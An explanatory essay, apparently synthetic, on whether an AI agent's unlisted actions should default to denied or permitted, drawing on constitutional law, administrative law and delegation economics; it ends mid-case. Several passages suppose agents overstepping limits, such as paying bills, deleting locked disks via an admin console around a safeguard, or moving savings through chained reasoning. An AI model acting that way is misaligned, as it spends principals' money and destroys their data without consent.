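# Enumerated or residual powers: the default rule for what an AI agent may do

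## Listed powers, general powers and the rule for what is left over

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks for someone by using tools such as an email account or a web browser. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, a term from the law of human agents. A principal who delegates a task also delegates some authority, and there are two old ways to write that authority down. The principal can list what the agent may do and withhold all other powers, or give the agent general power and list the limits.

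Suppose a woman tells her agent to "sort out my inbox", and it finds a plumber's invoice for £180, due on Friday. Her card details are saved in her browser, so the agent could pay the bill, but its instructions don't mention paying. She might be glad to have the bill paid, or she might be disputing it or have already paid in cash.

### Two drafts of one mandate

She might have written a longer note with two lists: the agent may read, label and archive messages and draft replies, but it may not delete anything or write to her employer. She could end the note with "and nothing else" or "and whatever else seems useful". Under either ending, the agent may label messages but not delete them. The ending matters only for something on neither list, such as the invoice.

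In general, the two endings differ only on unlisted actions, which no instruction or rule in force either grants or forbids. Let *G* be the set of actions the principal has granted and *P* the set she has forbidden, and let the prohibition win where an action is in both. Under the narrow ending, the agent may do whatever is in *G* and not in *P*. Under the broad ending, it may do whatever is not in *P*, which adds exactly the actions in neither set. If the lists covered every possible action, the choice of ending would make no difference, but nobody can write such lists for an inbox.

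Under the narrow rule, default-deny, the agent may do only what the principal has granted, while under the broad rule, default-permit, it may do anything the principal has not forbidden. Constitutional lawyers describe the same distinction in terms of enumerated and residual powers. A body has enumerated powers if it holds only the powers that a text lists for it, and whoever has authority over everything the lists do not mention holds the residual power.

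If the principal leaves off the last line, a default still applies, because the agent will either pay or not pay. The developer will then have set that default, perhaps without meaning to. The default covers only what remains after the grant has been interpreted, so someone must first decide whether "sort out" includes paying bills. An agent that reads its grant generously enough can pay the plumber even under default-deny.

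### Where four constitutions put the residue

Federal constitutions divide lawmaking between a central legislature and regional ones, and their drafters knew that the lists would run out.

Article I, section 8 of the United States Constitution gives Congress power over a list of subjects, including taxes, borrowing, commerce, coinage, post offices and a dozen or so others, and ends with the power to make laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out the rest. Under the Tenth Amendment, powers that the Constitution neither delegates to the United States nor prohibits to the states "are reserved to the States respectively, or to the people". James Madison had already written in Federalist No. 39, quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *The Tenth Amendment*, that the states keep "a residuary and inviolable sovereignty" over all subjects not on the federal list.

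On one reading, the Tenth Amendment changed nothing. The Constitution Annotated's *Tenth Amendment* (2022), part of the official commentary on the US Constitution, cites the Supreme Court's description of the amendment as a truism, that "all is retained which has not been surrendered". It was written down because of a dispute over the bill of rights. Supporters of the new Constitution had argued that listing rights would be dangerous. If the list forbade Congress to restrain the press, when nobody had given Congress any power over the press, readers might infer that Congress held powers beyond those listed. The first Congress added the rights anyway and stated the default alongside them to block that inference. A principal can invite the same inference. If she adds "never pay more than £500" to a short list of permitted tasks, her agent may infer that it can spend £180, even if nothing else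 on the list lets it spend money.

Congress also refused to put "expressly" before "delegated", although the Articles of Confederation had used it. The House voted the proposal down by 32 to 17. Leaving the word out left room for implied powers and for the later growth of congressional power.

Australia followed the American pattern. Section 51 of its constitution lets the federal Parliament legislate for the country's "peace, order, and good government" on some forty listed topics, including lighthouses, quarantine, currency and marriage. Section 107 leaves the remaining powers with the states by providing that every power of a colonial parliament shall "continue as at the establishment of the Commonwealth", unless the constitution withdraws it or gives it exclusively to the federal Parliament. The states needed no new grant because they already held general power.

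Canada's drafters used nearly the same phrase to the opposite effect. Section 91, in the Government of Canada's *The Constitution Acts, 1867 to 1982*, lets Parliament legislate for Canada's "Peace, Order, and good Government" on every matter "not coming within the Classes of Subjects" that the Act gives exclusively to the provinces. The second quoted phrase is the one that matters, and the legal commentary *Federal Distribution of Legislative Powers* suggests that "not coming within" would be a better name for the clause. According to the same commentary, the drafters expected that giving the leftover powers to Parliament would produce a strong national government.

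Section 91 lists many federal subjects, from the postal service to bankruptcy, but the drafters included the list only "for greater Certainty", and expressly not to narrow the general words before it. A list of powers may therefore give examples without setting a limit. Section 92 ends the provincial list with "Generally all Matters of a merely local or private Nature in the Province". Both levels of government therefore have a catch-all, and Canadian courts have had to work out how much of what is left over belongs to Parliament.

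India's constitution has three lists of powers: one for the Union, one for the states and one that they share. Under Article 248, Parliament has exclusive power over "any matter not enumerated in the Concurrent List or State List", including any tax that those lists do not mention. The assembly that wrote the constitution took up this clause on 13 June 1949 and, as *Residuary powers of legislation* records, adopted it without amendment or substantive debate. The only later change, in 2016, made it subject to a separate article on goods and services tax. The Union List also covers the residue in entry 97, which reads "Any other matter not enumerated in List II or List III". A reader who stopped at entry 96 would think that the Union had only the powers listed. An AI agent's list of permissions could end with a similar catch-all, so anyone inspecting it has the same reason to read the whole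 list.

### What the federal comparison leaves out

In a federation, the residual clause settles which government may act. It seldom means that no government can, because when one legislature lacks a power, another nearly always has it. If the US Congress may not legislate on some matter, a state usually may, and if an Indian state may not, Parliament may. The American text does allow for a power that no government holds. According to the Constitution Annotated, Supreme Court justice Joseph Story wrote in his 1833 commentaries that a power which the states' own constitutions do not vest in the state authorities "is retained BY THE PEOPLE".

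The agent with the invoice is ordinarily in the situation that Story treated as marginal. If it may not pay, there is no second agent with general powers to take over, so the power to pay stays with the woman, who may be on a plane. In a more federal design, the inbox agent could pass bills to a separate payments agent, but she would have to grant that agent authority too, and she would still keep any powers she had given to neither.

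For this reason, the four constitutions are better evidence of how people write and read residual clauses than of which default suits an agent. Madison could deny Congress a power and expect a state legislature to handle the matter, but a principal who denies her agent a power has to handle the matter herself.

### Private persons and public bodies

English administrative law is a closer comparison because it deals with whether a single body may act at all. The case usually cited is *R v Somerset County Council, ex parte Fewings*, which concerned stag hunting.

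The Quantock Staghounds had hunted since 1917 on Over Stowey Customs Common, 148 acres that the county council owned. On 4 August 1993 the council banned them from it, mainly on the ground, according to *Case precedent*, that the hunt involved "unacceptable and unnecessary cruelty" to the deer. The vote was 26 to 22, according to Casemine's *R v. Somerset CC Ex p. Fewings (Quantock Staghounds)*. A farmer who owned the common could have excluded the hunt for that reason or for none, but the council could not. Mr Justice Laws quashed the ban because, as Tan (1994) summarised in *Law Report*, the Local Government Act 1972 required an objective judgment about the proper management of the land, and moral objections to hunting had no place in it. The Court of Appeal upheld him by a majority in March 1995. The council held the common, as Magrath (1995) reported, for the "benefit, improvement or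 development" of its area, and most councillors had voted solely out of moral repugnance.

Public Law for Everyone's *Muddled thinking in the Supreme Court on the "third source"* (2013) quotes the general rule as Laws stated it. Individuals may do anything "which the law does not prohibit", but whatever public bodies do "must be justified by positive law". Sir Thomas Bingham, who presided over the appeal, made the same point with the vineyard owner in St Matthew's Gospel, who asks whether he may not do as he likes with what he owns. A private owner may do so within the limits the law sets, but a council may do nothing "save what the law expressly or impliedly authorises".

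The dissenting judge, Lord Justice Simon Brown, agreed with the council that the word "benefit" was wide enough to include the welfare of the deer. That dispute was about the scope of the power the statute granted. The council lost because it could not bring its reasons within the statute, whereas a private owner of the same land would not have needed statutory authority.

In *Fewings*, then, the default depends on the kind of actor, so the same act on the same land can be lawful for one owner and unlawful for another. The woman in the inbox example is in the same position as the farmer, since she may pay the plumber, dispute the bill or ignore it. Her agent looks more like the council because it handles someone else's property for someone else's purposes. The House of Lords Constitution Committee pointed to this difference in its 2013 inquiry, *The pre-emption of Parliament*, noting that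 a private person, unlike a government, spends his or her own money.

The same report deals with central government, which the maxim fits less neatly because, unlike a county council, it is not created by statute. In 1945 Sir Granville Ram, the government's chief legislative drafter, advised that for a department "one must look at the statutes to see what it may not do", which is a default-permit rule. The Treasury later stretched this advice into a "Ram doctrine", under which ministers can do anything a natural person can do unless legislation stops them. The committee rejected the doctrine as inaccurate. It also found that even Ram's memorandum no longer described the law, given what judicial review, human rights and the rules on public money now require.

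Some of Ram's idea survives. In 2000 the Court of Appeal allowed the Health Secretary to keep a list of people unsuitable to work with children, although no statute provided for one, because a private person could have kept such a list. The legal scholar Bruce Harris calls this liberty a "third source" of authority, beside statute and the royal prerogative, and gives distributing information and making contracts as examples. It does not cover acts that would break an existing law, interfere with someone's rights or enter a field that legislation already covers. Public Law for Everyone finds the theory compelling within those limits. Judges remain divided. In a 2013 Supreme Court case, Lord Sumption accepted that the Crown has some powers of this kind, while Lord Carnwath was wary of them.

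If Harris is right, both defaults can apply to the same body, depending on what it proposes to do. An agent's mandate could work the same way. It could distinguish between putting a coloured label on an email that no instruction mentions, which affects nobody's rights, and paying £180 out of someone's account, which does affect a person's rights.

### Capability, authority and disposition

The card details in the browser make the payment possible but do not by themselves authorize it. An agent's capability is what it can technically do with its tools and credentials, while its authority is what the principal has consented to its doing. Lord Carnwath drew much the same distinction for the Crown in an earlier case that the Constitution Committee quotes. He said that the Crown has the capacity to do whatever a private person can, but as an organ of government it may use that capacity only for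 the public benefit and for governmental purposes.

With software agents, the outcome also depends on the model's disposition, or what it tends to do when its instructions don't cover a situation. Training may incline one model to leave alone anything the instructions don't mention, and another to finish whatever looks unfinished.

An agent's capability, authority and disposition each have a default. The developer sets the default for capability. Connecting the agent only to functions for reading and labelling mail is default-deny, while giving it a whole browser and blocking a few sites is default-permit. The principal sets the default for authority in the last line of her note. The default for the model's disposition comes mostly from the company that trained it. These people may never have spoken to one another, and their defaults may not match.

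The agent will pay the plumber only if it is able and inclined to, but whether the payment is authorised depends only on the woman's consent. If she wrote "and nothing else" but left the agent a browser with her card in it, only the model's disposition prevents an unauthorised payment. A cautious model may leave the bill alone even if she wrote "whatever else seems useful". Removing the card would prevent the payment whatever her note said, but it would not stop every unlisted action, because the agent can use a listed tool for an unlisted purpose. For example, an agent that can send email can promise the plumber his £180 by Friday.

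### Asking

Instead of paying the invoice or leaving it, the agent can escalate, which means asking a person or another reviewer to decide before it acts. In agent software, escalation often takes the form of a permission prompt. Here, the agent would report that it has found a £180 bill due on Friday and ask whether to pay it.

An agent that can escalate still needs a default. While it waits for an answer it does not pay, just as it would not under default-deny. If no answer has come by Friday, it must again use one of the two defaults to decide whether to pay.

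Federations have similar procedures for extending the centre's powers. The Ministry of External Affairs' *Relations between the Union and the States* includes two of India's. Under Article 249, the upper house can, by a two-thirds vote of the members present, let Parliament legislate on a subject on the State List for up to a year at a time. Under Article 252, two or more states can resolve to let Parliament legislate for them on a matter that is otherwise theirs. Australian states can also refer matters to the federal Parliament. In each case the centre gains power over a named subject. The woman's reply to her agent can be equally narrow. She can approve a single invoice ("Yes, pay this one") or add an entry to the agent's list ("yes, and pay him whenever he sends a bill").

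## What each default costs when the list is silent

When an agent considers an action its principal never mentioned, default-deny risks a false denial (blocking an action she would have wanted), while default-permit risks allowing one she would have stopped. We can compare the two risks with a few lines of arithmetic.

As before, *G* is the set of granted actions. The set of forbidden actions is now *F*, because *p* will stand for a probability. *A* is the set of all actions the agent can take. Default-deny allows *G* minus *F*, and default-permit allows *A* minus *F*.

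Only the default-permit formula includes *A*. When a developer connects the agent to a new tool, *A* grows, and under default-permit so does the agent's authority, even though nobody has edited either list. Under default-deny, the agent may not use the new tool until the principal permits it.

### Weak permission and the closed world

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished two senses of "permitted" in *Norm and Action* (1963). An act is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted if the authority has also considered it and decided to allow it. Weak permission is enough under default-permit, while default-deny requires strong permission. Strong permission is evidence that the principal thought about the act and didn't mind it, but an act may be weakly permitted only because she never thought of it.

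In 1978 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter described the "closed-world assumption", under which a database user treats a statement as false if the database neither contains nor implies it. If an airline's timetable shows no flight from Leeds to Lima, a traveller concludes that the airline doesn't fly that route. Default-deny applies this assumption to the list of grants, and default-permit to the list of prohibitions.

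The closed-world assumption therefore cannot settle which default to use, because someone must first decide whether to treat the list of permitted actions or the list of forbidden ones as complete. An airline can treat its list of flights as complete because it knows all of them. A principal seldom knows every harmless action or every harmful one, so under either default she treats a list as complete when she knows it isn't. An agent that treated neither list as complete would have to classify an unlisted action as undecided and escalate it.

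### The threshold for permitting

Suppose a small company tells its agent to cut the monthly bill for online storage. The agent finds an old data disk that its instructions don't mention. Deleting the disk would save $50, but if someone still needs the data, replacing it would cost $5,000.

Let *p* be the probability that an unlisted action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is and *V* the gain if it is not. On average, permitting the action is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*. Denying it is worth nothing, since the disk stays where it is. Permitting is better when (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *pL*, which rearranges to

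*p* < *V* / (*V* + *L*).

With *V* = $50 and *L* = $5,000, the threshold is 50/5,050, or just under 1%. The company should let its agent delete such disks only if fewer than about one in a hundred still matter to someone. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so it would be the same for a saving of $5 and a loss of $500. If the loss and the gain were equal, it would be 50%.

Doing nothing can also cause losses. If the plumber charges a late fee on an unpaid invoice, *V* includes the value of avoiding that fee, which raises the threshold.

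A default covers many unlisted actions at once, and they differ in all three quantities. Putting a coloured label on an email might gain or lose a few cents. Deleting a disk might lose thousands of dollars, so a single bad deletion can outweigh years of useful labels. If the principal can tell the two types apart in advance, she does better with a separate default for each.

The formula also judges each action by itself. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that this misses risks that arise from combinations. An agent may have no access to sensitive data but still be able to approve another agent's access to it. Each permission looks harmless alone, so both could pass a 1% test that the pair would fail. Parisel offers a way to map such combinations in a company's systems, but the map doesn't show how often they do damage.

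### What asking is worth

Escalation adds a third option. Let *c* be the cost of asking, including the reviewer's time, and suppose the reviewer approves every good action and catches a share *q* of the harmful ones. Asking is then worth

(1 − *p*)*V* − *p*(1 − *q*)*L* − *c*.

Asking first yields the same gain from good actions as permission does, but the principal bears the loss only when the reviewer misses the harm. We can compare a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions with one who catches 14%, using the same figures for the disk and a $2 cost for asking.

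| Chance of harm | Permit | Deny | Ask (catches 90%) | Ask (catches 14%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +$45 | $0 | +$47 | +$44 |
| 2% | −$51 | $0 | +$37 | −$39 |
| 10% | −$455 | $0 | −$7 | −$387 |

At a 2% chance of harm, permitting deletions gains an average of $49 from harmless ones and loses an average of $100 from harmful ones. The careful reviewer cuts the average loss to $10, which leaves the company $37 ahead after the $2 fee. The careless reviewer cuts it only to $86, so the company would do better to forbid a deletion than to ask. At this level of risk, asking is better than forbidding only if the reviewer catches more than 53% of harmful actions.

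With the careful reviewer, asking is the best option when the chance of harm is between about 0.04% and 8.7%. With the careless one, that range shrinks to between about 0.3% and 1.1%, because below it the question isn't worth $2 and above it the reviewer misses too much harm. The usefulness of escalation as a middle course therefore depends heavily on how carefully people read permission prompts, which researchers can measure.

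### Why the chance of harm rises after a failure

The *p* in these sums is the chance that an unlisted action does harm, given that the agent is about to take it. It can be much higher than the share of harmful actions among all unlisted ones, because an agent doesn't pick unlisted actions at random. It often turns to them after the listed ones have failed.

Suppose the company lets its agent use an ordinary clean-up tool, and the tool fails on one disk because of a lock. The agent could still delete the disk through the administrator's console, which no instruction mentions. The lock may be left over from an old project, or a colleague may have set it because she needs the data. As an invented example, take 1,000 disks, of which someone needs 5. People have locked 4 of those 5, but only 100 of the other 995. The chance that deleting a disk does harm is 0.5% across all the disks, which is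 below the threshold. For the locked disks it is 4 in 104, or 3.8%, which is well above the threshold.

There are two other reasons to expect a higher *p*. A principal tends to grant the safe and useful actions she can think of, which leaves fewer of them among the unlisted ones. An agent that tries many routes until one works will use whatever route finishes the task, even one that works only because it bypasses a safeguard.

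If the clean-up tool failed because its server was down, the failure isn't a sign that someone needs the disk, and the chance of harm stays at 0.5%. The agent should therefore find out why the listed route failed before it tries an unlisted one.

### How much discretion a biased agent should have

So far the choice has been whether to allow a single action, but economists have studied how large a set of actions to allow. In the delegation problem that Bengt Holmström posed around 1980, the agent knows more than the principal but wants something slightly different. The principal cannot use payments to change what the agent wants, so she can only decide which actions to allow.

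Suppose a company director lets a travel manager book hotels for staff. The right price for a trip is equally likely to be anything from £100 to £200 a night, depending on facts that only the manager knows. He likes comfort and would always spend £10 more than the director thinks right. Her loss on each booking is the square of the gap between the price he pays and the right price.

This is the "uniform-quadratic" case, in which the state of the world (here, the right price) is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 and the agent's ideal action exceeds the principal's by a bias *b* (here, 0.1). *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) restates the result that, for *b* up to one half, the principal should let the agent choose anything between *b* and 1 − *b*. The agent never wants to go below *b*, so this amounts to a cap at 1 − *b*. In the example, the director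 should let the manager book any hotel up to £190.

The best cap equals the average right price in the cases where the cap stops the manager. A cap of £190 stops him when he wants to pay more than £190, which happens when the right price is above £180. Right prices from £180 to £200 average £190. A lower cap would keep his spending too low in the cases where it stops him, and a higher one would let him overspend too often.

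Without any discretion, the director books everyone into a £150 hotel, and her expected loss is 1/12, or 0.083. With full discretion, the manager always overspends by *b*, so the loss is *b*², or 0.01. With the cap, he overspends by *b* when the right price is below £180. Above £180, his error shifts evenly from £10 too much to £10 too little as the right price rises. The expected loss with the cap is *b*² − 4*b*³/3, or 0.0087. The typical errors, which are the square roots of these losses converted to pounds, are about £29 without discretion, £10 with full discretion and £9.30 with the cap.

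When the bias is this small, nearly all the benefit comes from letting the manager use what he knows, and the cap adds little. The cap matters more as the bias grows. If he wanted to overspend by £30, full discretion would give a loss of 0.09, which is worse than no discretion at all, but a cap of £170 would reduce it to 0.054. At a bias of £50 the cap falls to £150, the price the director would have picked herself, and delegation gains her nothing. In this model, the director can use an agent she only partly trusts, provided she narrows his scope as her trust falls.

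Political scientists call this the Ally Principle, and it does not always hold. Anesi and Seidmann keep Holmström's preferences but allow only a few equally likely states. A small rise in bias then usually shifts the whole set of permitted actions upward without making it smaller. The best set of permitted actions also has gaps. They give the example of a jury that leans towards agreeing on some verdict. If the jurors think the defendant may have committed murder but certainly did not commit manslaughter, the judge's instructions prevent them from settling on manslaughter as a compromise.

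A short list of approved options can even beat every possible cap. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example, restated here in hotel prices. Suppose the right price is either £140 or £190, with equal probability, and the manager again prefers to spend £10 more. If the director approves only a £140 hotel and a £190 hotel, the manager picks the right one each time, because the other is further from what he wants. A cap high enough to allow £190 also lets him book at £150 when £140 is right. The list works here because the director knows which two prices can be right. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that one unbroken range is best under certain conditions, which hold when the two parties' preferences are close enough.

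The director may know less than Holmström assumed. Jia shows that if the director knows only the average right price, a randomly drawn cap gives her a better worst-case result than any fixed cap, because no single pattern of trips can defeat it. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) proposes a related design in which the principal guarantees the agent a default action, or a small set of them, and randomly decides how much more discretion to add. The director may also be unsure of the agent's bias, as the user of a new AI model usually is. According to *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, a principal in that position who dislikes large errors strongly enough should set the same cap for every agent rather than offer different terms to sort them.

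Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They ask when a principal should prefer the agent's choice to her own on every decision she might face. Even if the two share the same goals, she needs what they call total trust, which means that whenever she learns the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she expects it to be at least *t* too. If their goals may differ, she must also come to agree with the agent's ranking of actions once she knows what it believes and wants. Hardly any human or artificial agent could earn that much trust.

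Delegation within one field requires much less. In one of their examples, the principal has no idea whether it will rain. The agent puts the chance of rain at 60% when rain is certain and at 40% when it is impossible, so its estimates are in the right direction but too cautious. The principal should let the agent decide any bet on rain, even though it will refuse to pay 90 cents for a ticket that is sure to pay a dollar.

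This favours a list of grants over a general power, because default-permit lets the agent decide matters in fields where the principal has never evaluated it. The argument assumes an agent with consistent beliefs and goals, and the paper concedes that AI systems built on neural networks rarely fit that description. It treats the result as a lower bound, because a less consistent agent would be even harder to trust with everything. It also notes that a more capable agent has more options and so faces different problems. A principal may trust the agent's judgement on her own problems and still have reason not to let it decide new ones.

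### Actions the principal has never heard of

In Holmström's model, the director can write her limit as "you may book hotels up to £190" or as "you may not book hotels above £190". The two allow the same bookings if the first is read as forbidding everything it doesn't mention. Together they cover every case, so there is nothing left for a default to decide. This equivalence depends on the principal knowing every possible action.

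*Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) drops that assumption. Its principal knows of only some of the available actions and can write a contract only about those. If the director lists the hotels the manager may use, he has to stay within the list. If she instead lists the ones he may not use, he has the same choices plus every hotel she has never heard of.

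The two defaults also give the manager different reasons to tell her about an unfamiliar hotel. Under a list of prohibitions, he gains nothing by mentioning it, because he may already book it and she might ban it. Under a list of permissions, he has to mention it to get her approval.

He can still choose what to tell her. Suppose she would set her limit at £190 if she knew the whole market, but she knows of no hotels near that price. Auster and Pavoni's formula implies that a manager with a £10 bias should conceal the hotels between about £182 and £198 and reveal the rest. The hotels nearest her £190 limit are then £8 below it and £8 above it, and the model breaks such ties in the manager's favour. She approves everything up to £182, plus the £198 hotel, which she would have refused if she had known about the ones in between. Her expected loss rises from 0.0087 to about 0.0095, which cancels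 about two-thirds of what she had gained from the cap compared with full discretion.

There is some evidence that advisers behave this way. In an earlier study of roughly 1,400 Italian retail investors, Auster and Pavoni found that less knowledgeable customers reported being offered fewer products and seeing those products as more extreme. The data are self-reported, so they are consistent with the theory but don't show that anyone hid the moderate products on purpose.

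The director could instead write "any hotel up to £190", which would cover hotels she has never heard of. This works well for a single feature such as price. Auster and Pavoni agree that a principal could describe unknown actions indirectly, but point out that whether this helps her depends on facts she is unaware of. A price limit allows a cheap hotel two hours from the meeting, because a rule about one feature doesn't restrict the others. The actions of an AI agent with a browser can seldom be ranked on a single scale.

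The two results apply to AI agents to different degrees. Concealment requires an agent that is biased and plans ahead. The gap between a list of permissions and a list of prohibitions requires neither, because a well-meaning agent can also take an action its principal never imagined. Unawareness also affects the threshold, because the principal cannot estimate *p* or *L* for an action that has never occurred to her. At best, she can estimate them for surprises in general.

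Auster and Pavoni also examine a form of asking, in which the director approves a list but lets the manager propose an additional hotel once he knows the details of a trip. If his earlier disclosures stay the same, this helps a director who gains from filling the gaps in a list, as in the hotel example. He can suggest a £185 hotel for a trip that needs one, and on average she is right to accept.

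But he may reveal less at the start if he expects to be able to ask later, because what he conceals affects which proposals she will accept. In the uniform-quadratic case, the director gains from allowing proposals only if she already knows of an option whose distance from her ideal limit is at most about 1.2 times the bias, which here means a hotel within about £12 of £190. If she knows the market less well than that, she should approve a list and refuse to reopen it. A reviewer who can judge a request only against the options she has heard of is therefore open to manipulation, however carefully she reads the request.

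### Ruled out but not ruled in

A list of permitted outcomes leaves open which of them will happen. *Agreeing Now to Agree Later* (Hart and Moore, 2004) treats a contract as such a list. The parties commit never to consider anything off the list, so the contract rules those outcomes out. It does not rule in the outcomes on the list, because it has no procedure for choosing among them, and the parties bargain over the choice later. For example, a concert promoter and a pianist may settle the fee and the general programme a year ahead and choose the exact pieces nearer the date.

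Such a contract is default-deny, so it rules out any outcome it doesn't list. Having no contract is equivalent to listing every possible outcome, since the parties can still agree on anything.

In the threshold calculation, the only reason to withhold permission was that an action might be harmful. Hart and Moore find a reason to keep a list short even when every outcome on the longer list is acceptable. In their example, a buyer needs a part that will be worth 20 to him, but only if he first spends money preparing to use it. The seller's cost will be either 10 or 16, with equal probability. The buyer and seller can fix the price at 10 now, or agree that it may be anything from 10 to 16.

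With the fixed price, they trade only when the cost is 10, because the seller will not sell at a loss. The buyer gains 10 half the time, for an average of 5. With the flexible price, they always trade. But they can now argue over the price when the cost is 10, and splitting the gains evenly sets it at 15. When the cost is 16, the price is 16. The buyer's average gain falls to 4.5, although the two parties' average combined gain rises from 5 to 7.

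If the buyer's preparations cost less than 4.5, the longer list is better because it never blocks a worthwhile trade. If they cost between 4.5 and 5, he will not prepare under the longer list, so the parties need the shorter one for at least part of their dealings. The shorter list will sometimes block a trade that both would have wanted, so by choosing it they accept some false denials in advance.

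An agent that negotiates for its principal could face the same difficulty. If a hotel learns that the travel manager may pay up to £190, it has less reason to offer him a room at £150. The director might therefore set a lower limit than is optimal in Holmström's model, even for a manager who shares her preferences exactly.

The comparison is limited because the parties in Hart and Moore's model can commit never to renegotiate, and each needs the other's consent to trade. A principal can ordinarily change her agent's mandate on her own at any time. If a short list blocks something she wants, she only has to answer the agent's request to add it, as long as the agent can reach her in time.

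## How a list of granted powers grows

The woman's list lets her agent read, label and archive messages and draft replies. It doesn't mention opening attachments, searching for an old message or creating a new label called "Bills". The agent cannot do the listed tasks properly without such steps, so anyone who applies the list has to add to it. Lawyers call these additions implied powers or, for an agent, implied authority. An agent's implied authority covers what the principal did not mention but the agent reasonably needs to do to carry out her instructions.

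A longer list would not solve the problem, because each new entry needs means of its own. Chief Justice John Marshall argued in 1819 that a constitution that spelled out every such means would be as long as a legal code. The US Constitution lets Congress "establish post offices and post roads", and he noted that Congress had inferred from those words the power to carry the mail and to punish people who rob it.

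It is hard to know where to stop when inferring further powers from a granted one. Poor schooling harms the post, as mail robbery does, because people who can't read send few letters. But hardly anyone would read the words "post offices" as granting a power to run schools.

### Congress and the commerce power

Marshall was writing in *McCulloch v. Maryland*. Congress had chartered a national bank in 1816, although the list of powers granted to Congress mentions neither banks nor corporations. Maryland taxed the bank, and James McCulloch, cashier of its Baltimore branch, refused to pay.

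In McCulloch v. Maryland, the Supreme Court had to decide what "necessary" meant in the "necessary and proper" clause, which ends the list of Congress's powers. Maryland argued that the word covered only means without which a listed power would be useless. Marshall replied that people often call a thing necessary when they mean that it is useful. The drafters had written "absolutely necessary" elsewhere in the Constitution, so they knew how to set a stricter test. They had also put the clause among the powers of Congress, not among the limits on those powers. A bank helped the government collect taxes, borrow and pay its armies, so Marshall held that Congress could create one.

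Under Marshall's test, a law's purpose must fall within the list, and its means must be appropriate to that purpose and not forbidden. The list therefore limits the ends Congress may pursue but leaves it wide discretion over means. Marshall also held that Congress could not use a listed power as a pretext for another aim, or claim a "great substantive and independent power", such as making war or levying taxes, by implication as a means to something else. He did not consider creating a corporation a power of that rank.

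The power to regulate commerce "among the several States" grew further when judges began to add up the effects of many people doing the same thing. A 1938 law limited how much wheat each farmer could grow, to keep prices up. Roscoe Filburn of Ohio had an allotment of 11.1 acres and sowed 23. The extra land yielded 239 bushels, for which he owed a penalty of 49 cents a bushel, or $117.11. He objected that wheat for use on his own farm was neither commerce nor interstate.

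In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court upheld a federal penalty on a farmer who grew more wheat than his quota allowed, even though the excess was for use on his own farm. The Court reasoned that a farmer who uses his own wheat doesn't buy it on the market. One farmer has a trivial effect on the price, but all the farmers in his position together have a substantial one, and the amount of wheat used on farms varied by more than a fifth of average production. Once a court counts the combined effect of everyone who does the same thing, it will struggle to find an activity that doesn't affect the national market.

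The Court did not again find private conduct beyond the commerce power until *United States v. Lopez* (1995). A student had taken a handgun to his San Antonio high school, and prosecutors charged him under a federal ban on guns near schools. The government argued that guns lead to violent crime, which raises insurance costs and discourages travel, and that frightened pupils learn less and become less productive workers. Chief Justice William Rehnquist answered that on this reasoning Congress could regulate almost anything. The Court struck down the ban by five votes to four. Having a gun near a school was not an economic activity, and the justices would have had to "pile inference upon inference" to connect it with commerce.

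Congress easily drafted around the limit. It soon re-enacted the ban for guns that have moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affect it, which covers nearly every gun. The Court also did not overrule *Wickard*, and in 2005 it used that case's reasoning to uphold a federal ban on marijuana that patients grew at home.

In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court considered whether Congress could require people to buy health insurance. Chief Justice John Roberts held that the power to regulate commerce applies only to existing commerce and does not let Congress force people into it. No other justice joined that part of his opinion, but the four dissenters reached the same conclusion in their own. The requirement survived because people who ignored it owed a payment to the tax authority, which a different majority of five upheld as a tax. Reading the commerce power narrowly made little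 difference because another power on the list, the power to tax, led to nearly the same result.

An AI agent could build a chain of reasoning like the government's in *Lopez*. Told to "sort out my inbox", it might reason that the inbox isn't sorted while it contains an unpaid bill, and that paying the bill requires money in the current account, and so transfer some from savings. Each step serves the one before it, but the transfer is far removed from the original request. The agent should therefore compare each implied step with the original grant, not with the previous step.

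### Was the list ever a limit?

*The Oldest Constitutional Question*, by the law professor Richard Primus (2025), argues that the list's main function was always to make sure that Congress had the powers on it, not to hold Congress back. The national government before 1789 had large debts and few ways to raise money, so there was good reason to list the taxing power explicitly and put it beyond dispute. On this view, the American list resembles Canada's, which was included "for greater Certainty", and the real restraints on Congress are elections and express prohibitions such as those in the Bill of Rights.

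Lawyers still routinely repeat that Congress has only enumerated powers. Primus (2016) suggested in *Why Enumeration Matters* that this maxim works as a "continuity tender", a ritual statement that connects lawyers with the founders but has no practical effect on government.

Defenders of the limit can point to Article I, which gives Congress the legislative powers "herein granted", and to the Tenth Amendment, which reserves the rest. In *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824) Marshall wrote that "the enumeration presupposes something not enumerated". The Constitution's supporters had also promised that the list would be a limit, and their case against a bill of rights depended on it.

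Primus answers that a list can cover everything, as a list of all the rooms in a house does. His critics accept the logic but say it doesn't settle the matter, because Marshall was writing about one particular list. Primus himself concedes that some lists imply a limit, so the dispute is over whether the evidence shows that this one does. Balkinization's *Why Did the Framers Enumerate Congressional Powers?* (2025), part of a symposium on the book, praised it but doubted that it would influence the courts soon.

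The defenders have better evidence of what voters in the 1780s were told to expect, but Primus more accurately describes the past eighty years, in which the Court has seldom held that a federal law exceeded the commerce power. A principal can prevent this argument by writing down whether her list is a limit or a set of examples. She will still face the question of implied powers, because even if the list ends with "and nothing else", the agent has to do unlisted things such as opening the attachments.

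### The company that could do anything

English company law at first held companies to a strict list of purposes, but it eventually adopted the opposite default. Under an 1862 law, a company's founders registered a memorandum with an "objects clause" stating its purpose. The objects of the Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company included making railway carriages and carrying on business as "mechanical engineers and general contractors". Its directors acquired a concession for a railway in Belgium and hired a contractor named Riche to build the line. The company later backed out, and Riche sued.

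In *Ashbury Railway Carriage v Riche* (1875), the House of Lords held that a company's contract to build a railway was void. The company's stated objects included acting as "general contractors", which the Lords interpreted from the surrounding words to mean contractors for work connected with mechanical engineering. Building a whole railway went beyond that. Even a unanimous shareholder vote could not have made the contract valid, because the company had no power to make it.

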